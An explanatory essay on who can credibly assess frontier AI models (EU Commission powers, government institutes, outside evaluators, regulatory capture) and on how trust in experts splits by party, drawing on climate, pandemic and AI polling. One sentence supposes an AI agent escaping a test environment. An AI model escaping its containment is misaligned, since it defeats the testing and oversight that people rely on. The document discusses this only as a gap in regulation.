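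The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

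| Assessor | Who pays | Who appoints | What it may inspect | Publishes freely? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | The company | The company | Almost everything | No | Only if managers agree |
| Outside evaluators | The company or donors | Themselves, but the company invites them | What the company allows | Depends on the contract | No |
| UK institute | Taxpayers | Government | What companies allow | Partly | No |
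| US centre | Taxpayers | Government | What companies allow | Partly | No |
| European Commission | EU budget | EU institutions | Models, documents and code | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes, within the EU |

The Commission's powers are limited because the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Companies may therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply when an agent escapes from a test environment. The Commission wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, but it has less to gain from protecting frontier labs than the Commerce Department does, because most of them are American. People may instead suspect European officials of being tough on foreign companies to help European ones.

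Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, developers of the most capable models should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have searched properly and can't find any.

### Can outsiders do the job?

That exception exists because good evaluators are scarce. Someone who can find a subtle flaw in a frontier model could usually earn far more by working for a lab. An unskilled evaluator may give false reassurance, because outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator found no danger because the model is safe or because the testing was poor. If the assessor in the earlier calculation missed half the dangerous models instead of a tenth, 5.3% of the models it cleared would be dangerous, nearly five times the earlier share.

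In aviation, the manufacturer's engineers supplied facts but took no part in drawing the conclusions. In New Mexico, the reviewers needed to know enough to find the weak points in somebody else's design for a waste site, but not enough to design one themselves. AI evaluators could work in a similar way, with company engineers explaining the model and outsiders choosing the tests. The outsiders would still need enough time with the model, and the right to say publicly when they hadn't had it.

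Capture is harder to prevent. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them, partly because companies care intensely about each rule while the public hardly notices. This can happen without corruption. An official who works with a company's engineers every week may come to see its problems as they do, and may hope to work there one day. AI institutes and labs hire from each other, so the institutes are at risk of capture.

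Publication rights offer some protection, because outsiders can then compare what an assessor found with what it recommended. Having more than one assessor also helps. Regulators in China and Europe, for example, grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. If the American centre cleared a model that the British institute or the European Commission thought dangerous, people would at least know that its safety was in dispute. But disagreement can also lower trust in all the assessors, and companies may try to give the most access to the friendliest one.

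### What if nobody has heard of the assessor?

An official at one British public body told the Food Standards Agency's researchers that people can't be expected to trust an organisation they don't know. Surveys about the agency support this. In 2002, 76% of people recognised the agency's name when asked, but only 13% named it as a possible source of information about food safety. In 2019, a third of those who had heard of the agency knew nothing about it except its name. AI evaluators are probably much less familiar, and few parents choosing a chatbot for their child will look up who tested it.

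But an assessor can influence people who have never heard of it. Airlines, insurers and foreign governments all considered regulators' views of the 737 MAX, and passengers were affected when the aircraft was grounded. A school might refuse to buy an AI tutor that had failed an outside test, or an insurer might charge more to cover it. Journalists can also use a published evaluation to question a company's claims. These intermediaries have the time and often the training to ask who paid for a test and who could veto the report.

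The benefit of independent scrutiny depends on whether people trust the intermediaries and whether the assessor can publish. A school can't act on a report that a company has kept private. For an audience that will never read the evaluation, the assessor's right to publish may therefore matter more than how well known the assessor is.

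## What happens when trust in experts divides by party?

An independent evaluator can't do much to convince people who think the evaluator is on the other side politically. Most American climate scientists have no product to sell, and they publish their data and check each other's work, but whether an American believes them still depends a good deal on how that person votes.

A risk claim becomes part of political identity when accepting or rejecting it tells other people which side you are on. Politicians often start this by taking opposite positions, and people with no time to study the subject adopt their party's view. Someone who then changes their mind about global warming, for example, may annoy their friends and relatives, even though their opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate.

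When trust in experts divides by party, a speaker's qualifications count for less. In a 2011 study, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans the distinguished CV of an invented scientist and varied whether he thought climate change was a serious risk. People were much more likely to accept him as an expert if his position was common among those who shared their values. They may have assumed that a scientist on the other side would say the same thing whatever the evidence showed. A listener who assumes this learns nothing from that scientist's warning, however able the scientist is.

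### Climate scientists in 68 countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025), which analysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general. Climate scientists scored lower in 43 countries and higher in six, with no significant difference in the other 19.

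This gap is small, and differences in the questions may explain some of it. The researchers measured trust in scientists with 12 questions about qualities such as expertise, honesty and openness, but used only one question for climate scientists. The score for climate scientists fell between two of the scores for scientists in general, above openness to feedback and below expertise.

The political pattern is harder to attribute to the questions, because people on the left and right answered the same ones. Overall, the gap between trust in scientists in general and trust in climate scientists was larger among people further to the right. In 28 countries, being right-wing was more strongly linked to distrust of climate scientists than to distrust of scientists in general. In 16 others, it was more strongly linked to trust in climate scientists than to trust in scientists in general. The first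 pattern is familiar from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. UNSW's *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists, but not everywhere* reports that in some countries in Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted climate scientists more than people on the left did.

Right-wing views don't lead to distrust of climate scientists everywhere. Omid Ghasemi suggests that political leaders' attitudes might explain the differences between countries better than people's own ideology. China fits this idea, since its government promotes climate policy and its people trusted climate scientists far more than other scientists. But a survey taken at one time can't show that leaders changed anyone's mind. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had the largest gap in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect people there fear that international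 climate projects will exploit the country's resources without benefiting them, which would be an economic concern rather than a partisan one.

Ghasemi and colleagues also cite research that found conservatives trust scientists in fields that help production, such as agriculture, more than those who study the damage production does. AI research includes both kinds of work. If the same pattern held there, conservatives would trust the engineers who build models more than outside researchers who study the harm models do. It is less clear how they would respond to warnings from the engineers themselves.

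### Masks and confidence in scientists

In February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks. He said masks would not protect the general public from the new coronavirus and health workers needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth masks for everyone, largely because of evidence that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Anyone who remembered the first announcement could reasonably wonder whether officials had doubted that masks worked or had mainly wanted to save them for hospitals.

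President Trump announced the new advice and said at the same briefing that he probably wouldn't follow it. People heard the change in advice and a cue from a party leader within minutes of each other, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how confident they are that scientists act in the public's best interests. The table shows the percentage with at least a fair amount of confidence. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

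| | April 2020 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| Republicans | 85% | 61% | 65% |
| Democrats | 91% | 86% | 90% |

The April 2020 survey was taken about three weeks after the mask advice changed, so the reversal did no obvious immediate harm to confidence. Republican confidence then fell to 63% by December 2021. By then Americans had also lived through lockdowns, school closures, a bitter election and arguments about vaccine mandates, and officials had changed the mask advice for vaccinated people twice more.

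Democrats and Republicans heard the same changes in advice, but between April 2020 and October 2023, confidence in scientists fell by five points among Democrats and 24 among Republicans. If the Democratic fall measures the effect of everything the two parties experienced alike, the other 19 points of the Republican fall are related to party. This estimate is crude because some Democrats may have defended scientists in response to Trump's attacks, which would hide damage done by the changes in advice. Partisanship and the changes in advice may also have worked together, since a politician who wants to call scientists unreliable can point to the changed advice on masks.

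Some Republicans who lost confidence had reasons of their own, beyond following a politician. In *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, says that people often object to policies that stem from science more than to the science itself. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to resist any finding that seems to require it. Jamieson also thinks that scientists lost some trust by failing to say that their conclusions might change, which agrees with the experiments on vaccine announcements.

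An experiment can separate the effect of a party cue from the effect of the advice itself. In a study published in 2022, Alexandra Flores and colleagues asked 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States, about policies for managing the pandemic. People supported a policy more if politicians from their own side had proposed it than if the other side had. Policies from nonpartisan experts or from both parties together had broader support. This is good evidence that party cues affected what people wanted governments to do, but the experiment doesn't show how much they reduced trust in scientists.

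### Did scientists fall alone?

Pew asked about eight groups, including police officers, business leaders and elected officials, and confidence in all eight fell between 2020 and 2023. Jamieson describes this as an institutional crisis that also shows up in science. On this view, much of the fall in confidence in scientists, from 87% to 73%, had little to do with anything scientists did. But a general loss of faith in institutions doesn't explain why that fall was mainly among Republicans.

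The political scientist James Druckman argues that part of the split comes from people changing parties. Religious Americans, who tend to trust science less, have moved towards the Republicans, while graduates have moved towards the Democrats. Suppose 85 of 100 Republicans trust scientists. If ten of those 85 leave the party and ten people who distrust scientists join, the number drops to 75 of 100 without anyone changing their mind about science.

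This re-sorting helps explain a divide that predates the pandemic. Pearson reports that the divide appeared between about 2005 and 2010 in the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about science since 1973. Re-sorting is a poor explanation for a 22-point fall among Republicans in 20 months, because few people change parties that quickly. It also can't explain the fall in the national figure, which doesn't change when people switch parties.

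### How far has AI gone down this path?

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way, according to Pew Research Center. Survey Center on American Life (2023) found that 26% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans had the narrower fear that AI would turn against humanity.

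Since then, liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap in worry about AI opened because liberals became more afraid, whereas the existing gap in trust in scientists widened during the pandemic because Republicans lost confidence in them.

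Other polls from 2026 differ on how divided the parties are. They include polls by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), YouGov (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*) and AP-NORC (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI* describes another by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group.

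| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
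| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The parties agree that AI is risky but disagree about how risky it is. The Wisconsin question counted everyone who thought AI was at least somewhat risky, so it could not show differences in how strongly people felt. When YouGov asked about very serious risks, it found a 24-point gap between the parties. The parties agree more about remedies. Most Republicans wanted a formal review of advanced models, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties differed more on whether it should prioritise protecting the environment and competing with other countries.

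One likely reason for the shift is that the president is now a Republican who has embraced the AI industry. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Pew found a similar shift in views on whether the United States is losing ground to other countries in science. In 2023, under President Biden, Republicans were seven points more likely than Democrats to say it was. By October 2025, Democrats were 33 points more likely to say so, though the Trump administration's proposed cuts to research funding had given them a reason to think so.

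If fear of AI partly reflects what people think of the president, the gap between the parties could close or reverse under a Democrat. The partisan gap in American opinion on climate scientists has not reversed when the other party has won the presidency.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He had used the same word for climate change. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

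In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

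Trump has been inconsistent about the danger of AI. A loyal Republican could have quoted him in September to dismiss the danger and in November to support guardrails. If he had called it a hoax every week for years, his supporters might have learned that only the other side believes in it. His most consistent position has been that the United States must not fall behind China. That is an argument about what the country would lose by slowing down, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous can make it.

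Many Republicans disagreed with Trump about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, at least ten days after the "hoax" remark, and 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Without earlier results for the same question by party, we can't tell whether the remark had lowered that figure. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of all adults in the same poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

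The Democrats had not won the public over either. In that poll, 23% trusted them more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, published on 29 September, put the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters. It recorded "no difference between the parties" only when people volunteered that answer, as 13% did. Many voters probably pick a party on AI when pressed but don't have much faith in it.

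### What cuts across party

The Republican Party is itself divided between a populist wing that distrusts Silicon Valley and a wing that is close to it. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to drop a proposal that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Voters seem to agree. In three surveys during 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative-leaning research group, found that large majorities in both parties opposed overriding state AI laws.

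Distrust of AI companies also crosses party lines, even though Republicans view most of them more favourably. In Quinnipiac's September survey, only 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders. Republicans and Republican leaners make up a little under half of adults, so even if that 24% were all Republicans, only about half the party would trust AI leaders.

Some warnings have had supporters from both camps. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic were similarly mixed. When readers see a name from their own side, they learn that agreeing is acceptable, and the experiment on pandemic policies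 suggests that this helps. But famous signatories can disagree about what should happen next, and the public may not notice who signed.

Using AI has not become a sign of party loyalty, as wearing a mask did. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Democrats more often work in jobs where AI is useful. The exception was the party gap in how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, which differences in education and occupation did not explain.

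### How to tell if the split has set in

One sign that trust in experts has divided by party would be a wider party gap among better-informed people. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 56% of Democrats with a college degree had a great deal of confidence in scientists, against 37% of Democrats without one. Among Republicans the figures were 15% and 13%. The party gap was 41 points among graduates and 24 among everyone else. If ignorance caused the split, the gap should be narrower among graduates. Pollsters could check whether the party gap on AI is also widest among the people who follow AI news most closely.

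Another sign would be a partisan split over the people making the claims. Research from the Annenberg Public Policy Center has linked watching outlets such as Fox News to beliefs about climate change, partly through what viewers think of scientists. In early 2025, liberals and conservatives still differed much less over AI scientists than over climate scientists. If the gap over AI scientists grew while opinions of scientists in general stayed the same, people would be starting to see AI researchers as representatives of one side.

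Researchers could also test for partisan division directly by showing people the same safety report while varying which party's politicians endorsed it and who ran the tests. If people's trust in the report depended on the endorsement but not on who ran the tests, party would matter more to them than the testers' competence or independence.

Votes in Congress will provide evidence sooner. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) compared the party with Trump on six issues. AI was not one of them, which suggests that it was not yet a standard partisan issue. The new Congress could change this by passing AI bills that Trump vetoes. Votes along party lines would give people a much clearer partisan cue than they have had so far, but another vote like the one by 99 senators would give them almost none.

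If the present differences between the parties became fixed, companies' reassurances would mainly persuade Republicans, and warnings would mainly persuade Democrats. Government testers would struggle to persuade both. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so its findings could gain believers in one party and lose them in the other each time the presidency switched parties, even if its staff kept testing models the same way.
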